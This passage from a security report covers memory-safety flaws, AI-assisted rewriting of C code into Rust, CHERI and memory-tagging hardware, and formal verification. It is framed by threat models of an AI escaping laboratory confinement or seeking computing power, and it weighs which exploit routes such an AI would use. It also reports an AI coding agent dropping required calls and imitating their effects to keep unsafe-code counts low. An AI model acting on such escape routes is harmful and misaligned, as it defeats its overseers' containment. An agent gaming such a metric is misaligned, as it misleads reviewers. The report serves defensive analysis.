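- With the 35 per cent for zero-days in 2025, it is about 11 per cent.
- With Stone's 67 per cent for zero-days in 2021, it is about 21 per cent.

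Each of these results is calculated from two numbers that come from different samples, one counting flaws and the other counting breaches, so none of them is a measurement. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, and two of them are memory errors. If they use each memory error against 5 chosen victims and each of the other flaws against 500, memory errors make up 20 per cent of the flaws but only 10 of 4,010 breaches, or about 0.2 per cent. If the victim numbers are swapped, memory errors account for 96 per cent of breaches.

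For everyday crime, 6 per cent is probably closer to the truth than 21. According to Help Net Security, CISA's review found that most break-ins came from criminals scanning the internet for simple, known flaws. The zero-days behind the 67 per cent were often used more narrowly. Stone describes governments using them against journalists, politicians and human rights defenders, who are far fewer than the victims of ordinary crime. The true share could be below 6 per cent if attackers use the simplest flaws most often, or above it if the memory errors on the KEV list, most of which began as zero-days, hit unusually many organisations.

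The 31 per cent is also a share of the 19,905 breaches in Verizon's chart, which leaves out those caused by staff mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. As a share of all breaches, each estimate would be about a tenth lower.

Verizon's figure also covers only the first step of a breach. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may then use a memory error in the operating system to gain full control of the machine. Verizon would record that breach under stolen login details, so the memory error would not appear in the estimate. Such second steps are common in serious attacks. Operating systems accounted for 44 per cent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, and gaining extra privileges was the second most common use of a zero-day, after running code on someone else's machine. Memory errors therefore probably contribute to more breaches than they start.

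The estimate also gives every breach the same weight, so a leaked list of school email addresses counts as much as the theft of an AI company's most valuable files. An attack that shuts down a power station without exposing any data would not count as a breach. In a takeover, control of a few important systems could matter more than thousands of ordinary data leaks, and average crime figures are little help in assessing those systems.

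Even an exact figure would overstate what memory safety could prevent, because some of the attackers would switch to another route.

### Would an AI choose the same flaws?

Attackers choose flaws partly by how much work it takes to exploit them. Hanley found that most of the recently exploited flaws were trivial to exploit. Charrier and colleagues note that injection often lets attackers run their own code on a machine without the complexity of a memory-corruption exploit. An attacker who can get in with an afternoon's work has little reason to spend weeks on a memory error. The low share of memory errors among KEVs may therefore partly reflect the price of the expert labour needed to exploit them.

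Some attackers still target hardened software, even though it takes more work. Commercial surveillance companies, which sell spying tools to governments, concentrate on phones and browsers, where years of hardening have removed many of the easier routes. Some of their attacks now need to chain three or more flaws together, but the companies continue because their customers will pay. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups.

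AI could make the same work affordable for many more attackers. In a hypothetical example, an injection exploit costs $1,000 in labour and a memory exploit costs $100,000. If AI cuts both costs by 99%, they fall to $10 and $1,000. Injection is still cheaper against any target with an injection flaw, but an attacker who could not afford $100,000 may now be able to attack targets that have only memory errors left.

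Verma's data gives some early support for this. Of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities, 15.6 per cent had a public exploit, compared with 4.1 per cent of all vulnerabilities published in 2026. In one case, 37 exploits for a flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, appeared in little more than a week. Verma concludes that the flaws attackers used in the past may become less useful for predicting future risk, and warns companies against delaying fixes for AI-found flaws just because the flaws look unfamiliar.

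The evidence that attackers are using these flaws more often is much weaker. Of the 185 flaws in that part of Verma's analysis, four (2.2 per cent) were on Securin's list of exploited vulnerabilities. That is about four times the general rate, but it rests on only four flaws. Garrity's larger count showed no such difference. Verizon's figures can't settle the question either, because they describe attacks from before AI-assisted discovery took off, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out.

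A capable AI would still have reason to take an easy route when one was available, as the models that reached real systems in summer 2026 mostly did. For an escaped AI looking for computing power, the share of memory-safety flaws among known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) is probably the better guide, and making software memory-safe would close only a minority of its routes.

If a laboratory had dealt with exposed passwords and careless settings, an AI trying to escape would have to get past the operating systems and isolation software that confined it. Much of that software is written in C and C++, so the figures for Windows and Chrome are more relevant here than those for everyday crime. Memory safety could remove a large share of its serious flaws, although AI may make the remaining logic flaws easier to find.

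## How fast can existing code be moved to memory-safe languages?

AI systems can now translate hundreds of thousands of lines of code in a few days or weeks. Checking the translation takes longer, and the original code's maintainers have to agree to use it. The pace therefore differs greatly between projects, and some of the slowest are projects an AI developer would rely on to keep an AI confined.

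### How much code there is to move

In 2024 CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia and Canada examined the code of 172 open-source projects that OpenSSF had listed as critical. About 174 million of the 315 million lines, or 55 per cent, were in memory-unsafe languages. A few very large projects contain most of this code. Nearly half of the projects had none, while in four of the ten largest it made up more than 94 per cent of the lines.

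The 174 million lines overstate the work. The list includes the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and two projects that are largely copies of it (kvm and linux-yocto-contrib). No project had more than 24.7 million unsafe lines. If each of the three kernels has about that many, leaving out the two copies reduces the total to roughly 125 million. Linux, Chromium and Gecko (the Firefox browser's engine) account for about two-fifths of that. CISA also counted test code, which attackers can rarely reach.

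Projects written in memory-safe languages often depend on unsafe code. Home Assistant, a smart-home program written in Python, has no unsafe lines among its own 1.8 million, but the 44 packages it depends on add about 44,000. CISA found the same pattern in the other two projects whose dependencies it traced. The unsafe packages commonly handled graphics, cryptography or compression. Many programs share such packages, so rewriting one can help every program that uses it.

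The Linux kernel matters most for confining an AI, because most large AI systems run on Linux servers. Its developers accepted the first Rust code in late 2022. By July 2026 Rust made up about 0.4 per cent of the kernel's 27.8 million source lines, or about 110,000 lines, according to Hansen, Damerau and colleagues (2026) in *Analysis and Visualization of the Linux Kernel's Software Evolution*. The amount is growing quickly. *XRust* (2026) reports that the drivers (the parts of the kernel that operate hardware) in an early 2024 version included only one Rust file, 95 lines long, and that developers have since added production-quality Rust drivers. These drivers still rely on kernel functions written in C. Hansen and colleagues do not expect Rust to replace C completely in the kernel in the foreseeable future.

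### Writing only the new code safely

From about 2019, Google's Android team moved new development to memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place instead of rewriting it. Google explained in 2024 that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people find and fix the flaws in older code over time. So if developers stop adding unsafe code, new memory errors stop appearing and the old ones gradually disappear.

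Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, although most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

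Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by then, and the team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, because people have had much longer to search the older code. Still, about 4 per cent of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, was in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot check, and at the older code's rate those lines alone would contain about 200 vulnerabilities.

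The switch also seems to have saved developers time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and that the team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. That removes one reason for companies to put off the switch, at least for new code.

Google's figures also allow an estimate of how long the old flaws last. Five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code if flaws last as long as they did in a 2022 study of open-source software, and 7.4 times fewer if they last as long as in Android and Chromium. If the number of flaws halves every *h* years, it falls by a factor of 2^(5/*h*) in five years, which gives:

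h = 5 × ln 2 / ln(density ratio)

The half-life is then 2.8 years if the ratio is 3.4, and 1.7 years if it is 7.4. A project that stopped adding unsafe code today would take about six to nine years to lose 90 per cent of its memory errors. After ten years, 2 to 9 per cent would remain.

Developers need time to switch languages. Google simulated a ten-year move of new development to memory-safe languages, in a codebase that doubled in size every six years. Memory errors fell substantially by the end of the simulation, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

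### Does old code really run out of flaws?

The calculation assumes that flaws become rarer as code ages, but its data can only include flaws that somebody found. Old code might have few known flaws because few are left, or because the remaining ones are hard for people to find.

Suppose a program has 1,000 memory errors. People can find 600 of them with their usual methods, but the other 400 are too obscure. If the 600 have a half-life of 1.7 years, only about 10 of them would be left after ten years. People would then find hardly any new errors and might conclude that the program was almost clean, although it would still have all 400 obscure ones.

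AI now finds flaws that people had missed for years, so existing code does contain long-hidden flaws, but nobody knows how many. Android's updates for November 2026 fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Google's figures for 2024 imply only about 150 in the whole year (36 memory errors, which were 24 per cent of the total). The two counts may cover different components, and the 200 include flaws of every kind, so the comparison does not show that old memory errors are resurfacing, but it gives little reason to think that Android is running out of flaws.

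AI could also make the old flaws disappear faster. Their half-life depends on how thoroughly people search for them, and maintainers with good AI tools can search much more thoroughly than they could in 2019. If they find the hidden flaws before attackers do, old code will end up safer than Google's figures imply. But attackers can search open-source code with the same kinds of tools, so a project that keeps its old code is relying on its maintainers to find the flaws first. Rewriting the code in a memory-safe language avoids the need to find memory errors before attackers do, and AI has made rewriting much less work.

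### Rewriting old code with AI

Google has begun to rewrite some older libraries. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how its security team used AI to translate giflib, a C library for GIF images, into Rust. Image libraries are a sensible place to start because they process files from strangers. The team used an automated migration process and kept the new version compatible with the old one, so programs using giflib would not have to change.

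The team checked the translation with differential fuzzing, in which a test program runs each of the fuzzer's odd inputs through both the C and Rust versions. If the outputs differ, the translation may be wrong. This works even when a library has few tests, because the C version supplies the right answers. It can miss errors on inputs that the fuzzer never generates. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version was as fast as the C version, and that AI translations still needed human oversight.

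Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, is a much larger example. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had translated about 535,000 lines from Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Zig, like C, leaves most memory management to the programmer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's reasons for the rewrite. Many of Bun's bugs were use-after-free errors, double frees, or memory that the program never released. Safe Rust largely rules these out, and Sumner wrote that compiler errors give better feedback than a style guide.

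Thirty teams like Bun's, working at the same pace, could translate 125 million lines in about three months. Most projects would go more slowly, because Bun's developers wanted the change and already knew the code. Someone translating an unfamiliar library would first have to find out what it is supposed to do.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, moved more than 800,000 lines of the software behind its Copilot assistant to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how GitHub made the change gradually, in 128 batches, with automated tests and human review, while continuing to release new versions. Engineer's Codex reported in November 2026 that the engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000, or around 15 cents a line. The original was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so the rewrite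 probably removed few memory errors, but it is good evidence about the speed and cost of large rewrites.

Checking translated code can take much longer than translating it. *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation* (2026), a paper on scientific software, reports that AI agents translated and verified a 31,000-line C++ program in less than 20 hours. Other programs took weeks, and most of that time went on validation and optimisation.

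### How good are the translations?

Researchers have built dozens of AI systems for translating C to Rust, and the best results have improved quickly. In *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (November 2025), Dehghan, Sun and colleagues tested a system called Rustine on 23 C programs, the largest of which had 13,200 lines. All the translations compiled, and together they passed 87 per cent of the individual checks in the programs' tests. The average translation cost about 48 cents. When a translation failed some checks, human developers needed an average of 4.5 hours to finish it.

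Reboot, from June 2026, handles larger programs. It first strips a C program down to a minimal working version and translates that into Rust. It then restores features one group at a time, testing the whole program at every step. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used it on six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. People had to step in 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time.

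All six translations passed every test that Reboot had been given, but they passed only 62 to 92 per cent of new tests. A library that fails even 8 per cent of reasonable tests would break many of the programs that use it, so these translations would need more work before they could replace the originals.

Translation did improve security. The team put 20 known historical flaws back into one of the interpreters, and the Rust version had none of the memory errors among them. But most of the translated programs ran roughly 30 to 50 per cent slower than the originals, which may put off some maintainers.

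C++ is harder to translate than C, because much of a program's behaviour is implicit and spread over many files. In *Req2Rust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write down what the original program must do before designing the Rust version. On seven C++ projects, the translations passed 91.9 per cent of tests, compared with 69.5 per cent for an ordinary coding agent using the same model. On five modules of the OpenHarmony operating system, the figures were 87.9 and 45.4 per cent.

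About 1.8 per cent of Req2Rust's code for the seven projects was unsafe, against 0.3 per cent for the ordinary agent. Some of the OpenHarmony modules have to call C++ services elsewhere in the system, which requires unsafe blocks in Rust. The ordinary agent sometimes avoided these blocks by leaving out the calls and imitating their effects in its own code, so its lower figure was not always a good sign. A partly translated project also needs some unsafe code where the old and new parts meet.

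People can reduce the remaining unsafe code with extra effort. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes translating a 12,500-line C program in 37 developer-hours over four days. During the later stages, the number of unsafe blocks in one half of the program fell from about 86 to 40.

This cleaning up matters because a translation that closely follows the C code can also reproduce its flaws. In *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 116 small C programs, each with a known memory error. Of the 464 translations, 177 still had the original error, which shows that a program written in Rust isn't necessarily memory-safe. The tools all dated from before mid-2025, and most began with a literal translation into unsafe Rust, so the result is weak evidence about newer systems such as Reboot.

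### Can anyone trust the success rates?

A translator's reported success rate is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) ran the published translations of eleven AI systems alongside the original C on newly generated inputs. All eleven systems had released faulty translations, and about one in eight of the translations tested had at least one defect. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases the check had never compared the translation with the original on an input that would have revealed the defect.

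One of the faulty programs was a version of *tail*, a basic utility that prints the end of a file. When asked for the last three bytes, it printed the last three lines. Many of the other defects affected only odd or extreme inputs, but 93 of the 160 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary ones. There may well be more defects that the tests missed. In a trial with planted errors, Hassnain's tests caught between 20 and 91 per cent of them, depending on the system.

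Few of these defects would let an attacker in directly, but the defects would still discourage maintainers, and a mistranslated permission check could make a secure program insecure. An audit of the Rust utilities in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, found flaws that memory safety does not prevent.

Hassnain's results are more encouraging about testing itself. When a system compared all of a program's output with the original's, it caught the defects on the inputs it tried. Broader differential testing would probably remove many of these defects, and proving mathematically that the two programs behave identically could in principle remove the rest.

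Through its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), the US military research agency DARPA funds several teams to develop automatic translators, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates independently. According to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026), wholesale rewrites have been largely impractical because of old programs' size and their performance and certification requirements, but advances in AI and programming tools have opened the possibility of automating them. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a public set of 150 C programs from TRACTOR and an evaluation report that covers correctness and safety. The report combines the teams' results, so outsiders cannot tell which translator did best.

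Hidden tests help, but they can miss many defects. One of Hassnain's eleven systems had translated a DARPA collection of programs that came with tests the system could not see. Of the 149 translations Hassnain checked, 36 had defects, and 26 of those had passed the hidden tests. About half the defects came from differences in how C and Rust read numbers. For example, C's usual functions accept a number with a space in front of it, but Rust's usual function rejects it.

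### How much could move by 2030?

The most ambitious public plan is the Great Refactor, which IFP proposed in August 2025. A new non-profit would secure 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030 by translating them into memory-safe languages. This would cost about $100 million, or a dollar a line, with roughly 70 per cent spent on expert staff. The non-profit would start with libraries that have few maintainers, and would help maintainers and users switch to the translated versions.

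The translation itself looks affordable. At GitHub's 15 cents a line, using AI to translate all 125 million unsafe lines in CISA's projects would cost under $20 million. At the slower, more closely supervised pace of *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, the work would take about 200 person-years, which is less than a large software company's staff works in a week. Large programs are harder to translate than small ones, so the true figures could be several times higher, but the translation would still be affordable.

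Much less code is likely to end up in use. As of December 2026, a plausible estimate is that projects will have replaced 10 to 60 million of those 125 million lines in their official releases by the end of 2030. About 75 million of the lines are outside Linux, Chromium and Gecko. If maintainers accept translations of about an eighth of that code, mostly small libraries like giflib, the total would be about 10 million. If they accept four-fifths, it would be 60 million, but that would require something like the Great Refactor to go well. Both fractions are guesses. Devices would get the new versions later, once someone installs them.

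The range excludes the three giant codebases because they seem more likely to change piece by piece. Chromium has already switched to Rust code for reading PNG images, web fonts and a common data format. The Linux kernel will probably still be mostly C in 2030, so an AI developer that relies on it to confine its AI systems will need some other protection against memory errors.

Testing is the limit that AI seems most likely to ease. IFP wants to start with libraries that have too few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation, and libraries with too few maintainers often have too few tests. AI can write more tests and compare the old and new versions on far more inputs than people could. Somebody still has to decide whether an odd behaviour in the old version is a bug or something that users depend on.

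Maintainers' consent is harder to obtain. Many are volunteers who know C well but hardly know Rust, and accepting a translation means taking responsibility for code they did not write and may not understand. If they refuse, the translators can publish a separate version, but must then maintain it themselves and persuade the developers of every program that uses the library to switch. IFP plans to involve maintainers early and to lobby the people who assemble Linux distributions, whose choices reach many users at once.

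All these figures are for open-source code. Companies also own a great deal of C and C++ that outsiders cannot see, and CISA did not try to measure it. Only the owners can practically translate that code, and customers cannot easily check the quality of the translation. The makers of old industrial controllers and household devices may have gone out of business or lost the source code, so for much of that equipment nobody is left who could release a rewritten version.

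## How much can hardware protect code that is never rewritten?

A processor can block many of the memory errors in old C and C++ programs without anyone rewriting them. In most cases somebody still has to recompile the program, converting its source code into instructions for the new chip, but that is far less work than translating it into another language. Jenkinson (2024) estimated that there were roughly 10 billion lines of open-source C and 3 billion of C++, compared with 40 million of Rust.

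CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the US research institute SRI International, offers the strongest protection of this kind, but very few CHERI chips are on the market yet. Memory tagging, a weaker protection, is already in phones and some servers.

### How CHERI checks each access

Programs use pointers to find things in memory. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number that gives an address. If a mistake or an attacker changes the number, the processor uses the new address.

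CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability holds an address and adds:

- bounds, which are the limits of the memory it can reach
- permissions, such as whether the program may read or write there
- a validity tag, a hidden bit that shows whether the capability is genuine.

On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as many as an ordinary pointer. The hardware stores its tag separately, where programs cannot set it directly. *PoisonCap* (2026), a paper on an extension to CHERI, explains that the processor checks the tag, permissions and bounds before it completes any access.

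Suppose a program reserves a 16-byte buffer at addresses 1600 to 1615. It receives a capability whose lower bound (base) is 1600 and whose upper bound (top) is 1616, the first address past the end. Under the CHERI specification from RISC-V International (2024), which maintains an open processor standard, the program may access address *A* only if:

base ≤ *A* < top

The rule applies to every byte of an access. Reading byte 1615 works, but writing to byte 1616 causes an error, which normally stops the program. Reading eight bytes from address 1612 also fails, because the last four are outside the buffer.

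Changing the capability does not help an attacker. If a flaw lets someone overwrite its address with 5000, the hardware clears the tag because ordinary data has replaced part of the capability, and the program can no longer use the capability. Software can narrow a capability but never widen it, so a library given access to only the first eight bytes of the buffer cannot extend that access to all 16.

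### Use-after-free

Bounds do not prevent use-after-free errors, because the old address is still within the old bounds. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra software that CHERI systems need to prevent these errors. When a program frees its 16-byte buffer, the system quarantines the memory instead of reusing it. A routine later searches the program's memory for capabilities that point into quarantined areas and clears their tags. It can find these capabilities reliably because the tags distinguish them from ordinary numbers.

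Another part of the program can receive the memory only after this search. Until then, the old capability still works, but it reaches only memory that no other part is using.

The method does not cover the stack, the area where programs keep short-lived data. It is also hard to use in an operating system's kernel, which reserves and releases memory very frequently. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, does not yet have it in the kernel, and Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether a practical version is possible. Researchers are still working on the problem for larger processors, as in *PICASSO* (2026) and *FRESCO* (2026).

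### Compartments

Because programs cannot forge or widen capabilities, developers can also use capabilities to sandbox parts of a program. They divide the program into compartments, each of which can reach only the memory it has a capability for. For example, the compartment that displays pictures might be allowed to read one image file and write to one area of the screen, but not to read passwords held elsewhere in the program.

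Ordinary sandboxes usually put each part of a program in a separate process, and passing data between processes takes time. Grisenthwaite (2022), of the chip designer Arm, reported that CHERI compartments could be orders of magnitude faster, which would make it practical to use many more of them. As with other layered defences, the extra steps an attacker must take would probably delay a capable AI less than they would delay a person.

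### How many past flaws would CHERI have stopped?

In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020), Microsoft's security team examined every memory-safety vulnerability reported to the company in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have reliably stopped at least two-thirds of them. If memory errors made up 70 per cent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities, that is about 47 per cent of the total. The team also wrote working exploits for a CHERI test system, and found that protection against use-after-free errors and confusion between types of data needed more work.

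UKRI (2025), the British research funder that supported much of this work, is more optimistic. It claims that recompiling code for CHERI would deal with 100 per cent of past memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the share ranges from 70 to 100 per cent in the analyses it cites, depending on the software.

In *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) reviewed several years of security reports for the X11 display system, the Qt toolkit, the KDE desktop and five common libraries. They also looked at what compartments could add.

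| Software | Reports reviewed | Stopped by memory protection | Stopped with compartments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| X11 | 11 | 10 | 10 (91%) |
| Qt | 11 | 4 | 9 (82%) |
| KDE | 28 | 4 | 12 (43%) |
| Libraries | 22 | 8 | 22 (100%) |
| Total | 72 | 26 (36%) | 53 (74%) |

More than half of the benefit therefore came from compartments, which the team had only sketched on a whiteboard. Memory protection alone did better against the worst flaws, and would have stopped all eight in the libraries that could have let an attacker run code. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because all three authors had helped to develop CHERI and they judged the flaws without trying to attack a protected system.

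The results are weaker for operating-system kernels, which an AI developer would rely on to keep an AI confined. Li and colleagues at the University of Utah reviewed 439 past flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels. CHERI would have blocked 61 per cent of them with use-after-free protection and 35 per cent without it. The lower figure better reflects what CheriBSD can do now. CHERI did block the most severe kinds, which could give an intruder control of the machine. The team estimated that CHERI with use-after-free protection would have stopped 70 per cent of a subset of Linux driver flaws, compared with 84 per cent for a rewrite in Rust.

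### What it costs in work and speed

The desktop team changed roughly 1,600 of about 6 million lines, or 0.026 per cent, and the study took three months of staff time. At the same rate, adapting all 13 billion lines of open-source C and C++ would mean changing about 3.4 million lines. The true number would probably be higher, because some kinds of software need far more changes. Programs that run JavaScript, which are frequent sources of vulnerabilities, are one example, since many of them generate machine code as they run or store pointers in a compressed form.

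Converting a kernel takes more effort than converting a desktop program, but much less than rewriting it. Li and colleagues found that the main work of converting the FreeBSD kernel took seven months, after years of preparation, and that drivers often needed only a couple of lines changed. Over 10,000 open-source packages now run on CheriBSD, according to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Roadmap for Linux*.

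Speed is a bigger uncertainty. Most measurements come from Morello, an experimental processor that Arm built within a year by adding CHERI to an existing design. Capabilities are twice as large as ordinary pointers, so fewer fit in the processor's fast memory, and programs with many pointers slow down most.

Full protection added 28 per cent to the running time of a standard set of test programs, according to *Initial results*, a page of Morello measurements. Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023) reduced this to about 15 per cent in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* by relaxing some of the protection to work around a weakness in the chip. Two corrections to the design, tested on reprogrammable hardware, brought it down to about 6 per cent. They estimate that protection on a well-designed future chip would add only 2.2 to 3.2 per cent.

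Database software did worse. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) measured slowdowns of 20 to 60 per cent on Morello. A cloud company facing a 28 per cent slowdown would need about 28 per cent more servers for the same work, which few would accept for security alone. At 3 per cent the cost would hardly matter, but nobody has yet built the fast commercial chip needed to test that estimate.

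### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) uses a simpler check. It gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags, and each pointer carries the tag of the block it is meant for. If a pointer's tag differs from the tag of the memory it accesses, the processor reports an error.

In the earlier example, the buffer at 1600 might be red and the next block blue, so a red pointer could not write to byte 1616. When the program gives the buffer back, the system can recolour it, so old pointers stop working. But if the program had asked for only ten bytes, CHERI would catch a write to the eleventh while MTE would miss it, because all 16 bytes have the same colour.

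With only 16 colours, a stray pointer also has about a one-in-16 chance of matching by luck. RISC-V International designed its version of CHERI not to rely on short random numbers, because attackers can learn or guess them.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker is doing. If an escaped AI looking for computing power tried one blind guess on each of 1,000 similar machines, about 60 guesses would succeed, and the errors on the rest might not matter. But an AI trying to get out of a closely watched laboratory would probably set off an alarm on its first attempt.

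Tagging has the advantage of being available. Meignan--Masson and colleagues ran it on a commercial Arm server, where it slowed databases by about 10 per cent and needed much less adaptation than CHERI. Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It combines tagging with software that keeps different types of data apart and with measures to stop attackers from learning the tags. In May 2026, researchers reported an AI-assisted exploit against the memory protections of Apple's M5 chip. The x86 processors in most PCs and servers do not have tagging yet, but a version called ChkTag is in development.

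### Which CHERI chips can people buy?

As of December 2026, nobody can buy a phone, laptop or ordinary server with CHERI. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) explains that Arm made Morello boards only in a limited run for industry partners. The products closest to the market are microcontrollers, the small chips that run a single device such as a pump or a sensor.

The British company SCI Semiconductor makes a CHERI chip called ICENI. It uses CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices that includes full use-after-free protection and compartments. *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) gave early 2026 as the planned date for high-volume production, but CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first batch only in March. The chip runs at up to 250 MHz, a tenth of Morello's clock speed.

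*SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reports that by September SCI had orders worth more than £2 million and more demand than it could meet. Even at £1 a chip, those orders would come to about two million chips, while manufacturers sell tens of billions of microcontrollers a year. In November, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described the company as developing the range. Developers can also try CHERIoT on Sonata, a test board that cost about £330 in 2025.

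Other companies can license a CHERI design from the processor company Codasip instead of creating their own. *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company is concentrating on this kind of secure processor. Codasip (2025) announced that one customer, EnSilica, plans a microcontroller for equipment with a long working life.

CHERI is further from use in servers. RISC-V International's specification still lists CHERI support for hypervisors as experimental. Hypervisors are the software that separates the virtual machines on a shared server, and cloud companies could hardly adopt CHERI without support for them.

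### How long replacement would take

A new chip protects a device only once somebody replaces the old one. If owners replace equipment at a steady rate, the protected share is roughly:

protected share = share of new units with protection × years on sale ÷ working life

The table assumes that every new unit has the protection. The working lives are rough assumptions.

| Equipment | Assumed working life | Protected after three years | Time to reach 90% |
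|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 4 years | 75% | 3.6 years |
| Servers | 6 years | 50% | 5.4 years |
| Industrial equipment | 20 years | 15% | 18 years |

CHERI will probably protect well under 1 per cent of the phones and servers in use at the end of 2030, since designing a new high-performance processor usually takes several years. Industrial equipment could adopt CHERI sooner, but it is replaced more slowly. If a twentieth of it is replaced each year, and a tenth of the new units sold from 2028 to 2030 have CHERI, 1.5 per cent of all industrial equipment would have it by the end of 2030 (0.10 × 3 ÷ 20).

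Memory tagging should spread much faster in phones. Apple sells about a fifth of new phones, so about a fifth of phones in use could have tagging switched on by the end of 2030 even if no other company followed. If the large Android manufacturers switched it on by default from 2027, the share could reach half or more.

An escaped AI could look for machines that nobody has replaced, but an AI developer can choose its own servers without waiting for everyone else to replace theirs. The developer could buy Arm servers with memory tagging today for some of the machines that confine its AI systems, but it will probably not be able to buy comparable CHERI servers before 2030.

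### What hardware cannot stop

Neither CHERI nor tagging can detect whether a program is doing what its designers intended. In the desktop study, 16 of the 28 KDE reports would have remained, nearly all of them design or logic errors. One flaw made the KDE email program send messages unencrypted when the user had asked for encryption, and every memory access involved could have been legal.

Software can also misuse access that it legitimately has. Suppose the 16-byte buffer holds a user's name in the first eight bytes and a marker for administrator rights in the last eight. If the program has one capability for the whole buffer, a name that is too long could overwrite the marker without going out of bounds. To prevent this, developers have to create a narrower capability that covers only the name. Li and colleagues found places in the CheriBSD kernel where the code deliberately loosens the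 bounds, and one function that returns a capability to all of the machine's physical memory.

When CHERI catches an error, the program usually crashes. That is much better than letting an intruder take control, and the desktop study counted such flaws as stopped. But the flaws in all ten X11 reports that CHERI would have stopped could still have crashed the display system or a program using it. An attacker who wants to shut down a power station's control system might only need a crash. Dividing software into compartments can sometimes limit the damage, because only the part that failed has to restart.

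Another gap is side channels, through which a program can reveal secrets without breaking a memory rule, for example by how long an operation takes. One reply in *microarchitectural attacks*, a discussion on Arm's community forum, says that any resistance Morello has to such attacks is "entirely coincidental". Researchers have explored extensions to CHERI that deal with some side channels, but the basic design does not include them. A machine-checked proof covers key security properties of Morello's instruction set, but it applies to what the instructions do, not to how long a particular chip takes to carry them out.

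## What can mathematical proof guarantee about software?

A mathematical proof can establish that a program behaves in a stated way on every possible input, while testers can try only some inputs. Formal verification means writing such a proof in a form that a computer can check. It can rule out the design and logic errors that safe languages and capability hardware leave in place, but only if someone has stated precisely what the program should do.

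### The parts of a verified system

Suppose a clinic lets patients look up their own medical records online. Its program takes a patient's identity, *u*, and a record number, *i*, and searches the database, *D*. If record *i* exists and belongs to *u*, the program returns it. Otherwise it returns an error message.

The specification states what the program must and must not do. The clinic wants no patient to receive someone else's record:

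if get(*u*, *i*, *D*) returns a record *r*, then owner(*r*) = *u*

The proof covers the program's two branches. In the first, the program returns a record only after checking that its owner matches *u*, so the statement holds. In the second, it returns no record, so there is nothing to prove. A proof checker, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, then confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The result holds for every patient, number and database.

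But suppose the error message reads "Record 4417 belongs to J. Brown". A stranger who types in numbers can find out who attends the clinic. The proof still succeeds, because the specification covers only records and the message isn't one. A program that never returned anything would also satisfy the specification.

To stop the leak, the clinic could require that a patient's own records alone determine what that patient sees. For any two databases *D* and *D′* that hold the same records for *u*:

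get(*u*, *i*, *D*) = get(*u*, *i*, *D′*)

The message about J. Brown breaks this rule, since deleting Brown's record would change the reply. A plain "not found" satisfies the rule, but the rule doesn't cover response time. If the program takes slightly longer to answer when a record exists, a patient who times the replies could still learn that it exists. Whoever writes the specification has to think of such cases, and the checker doesn't warn them when they miss one.

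### seL4, a verified kernel

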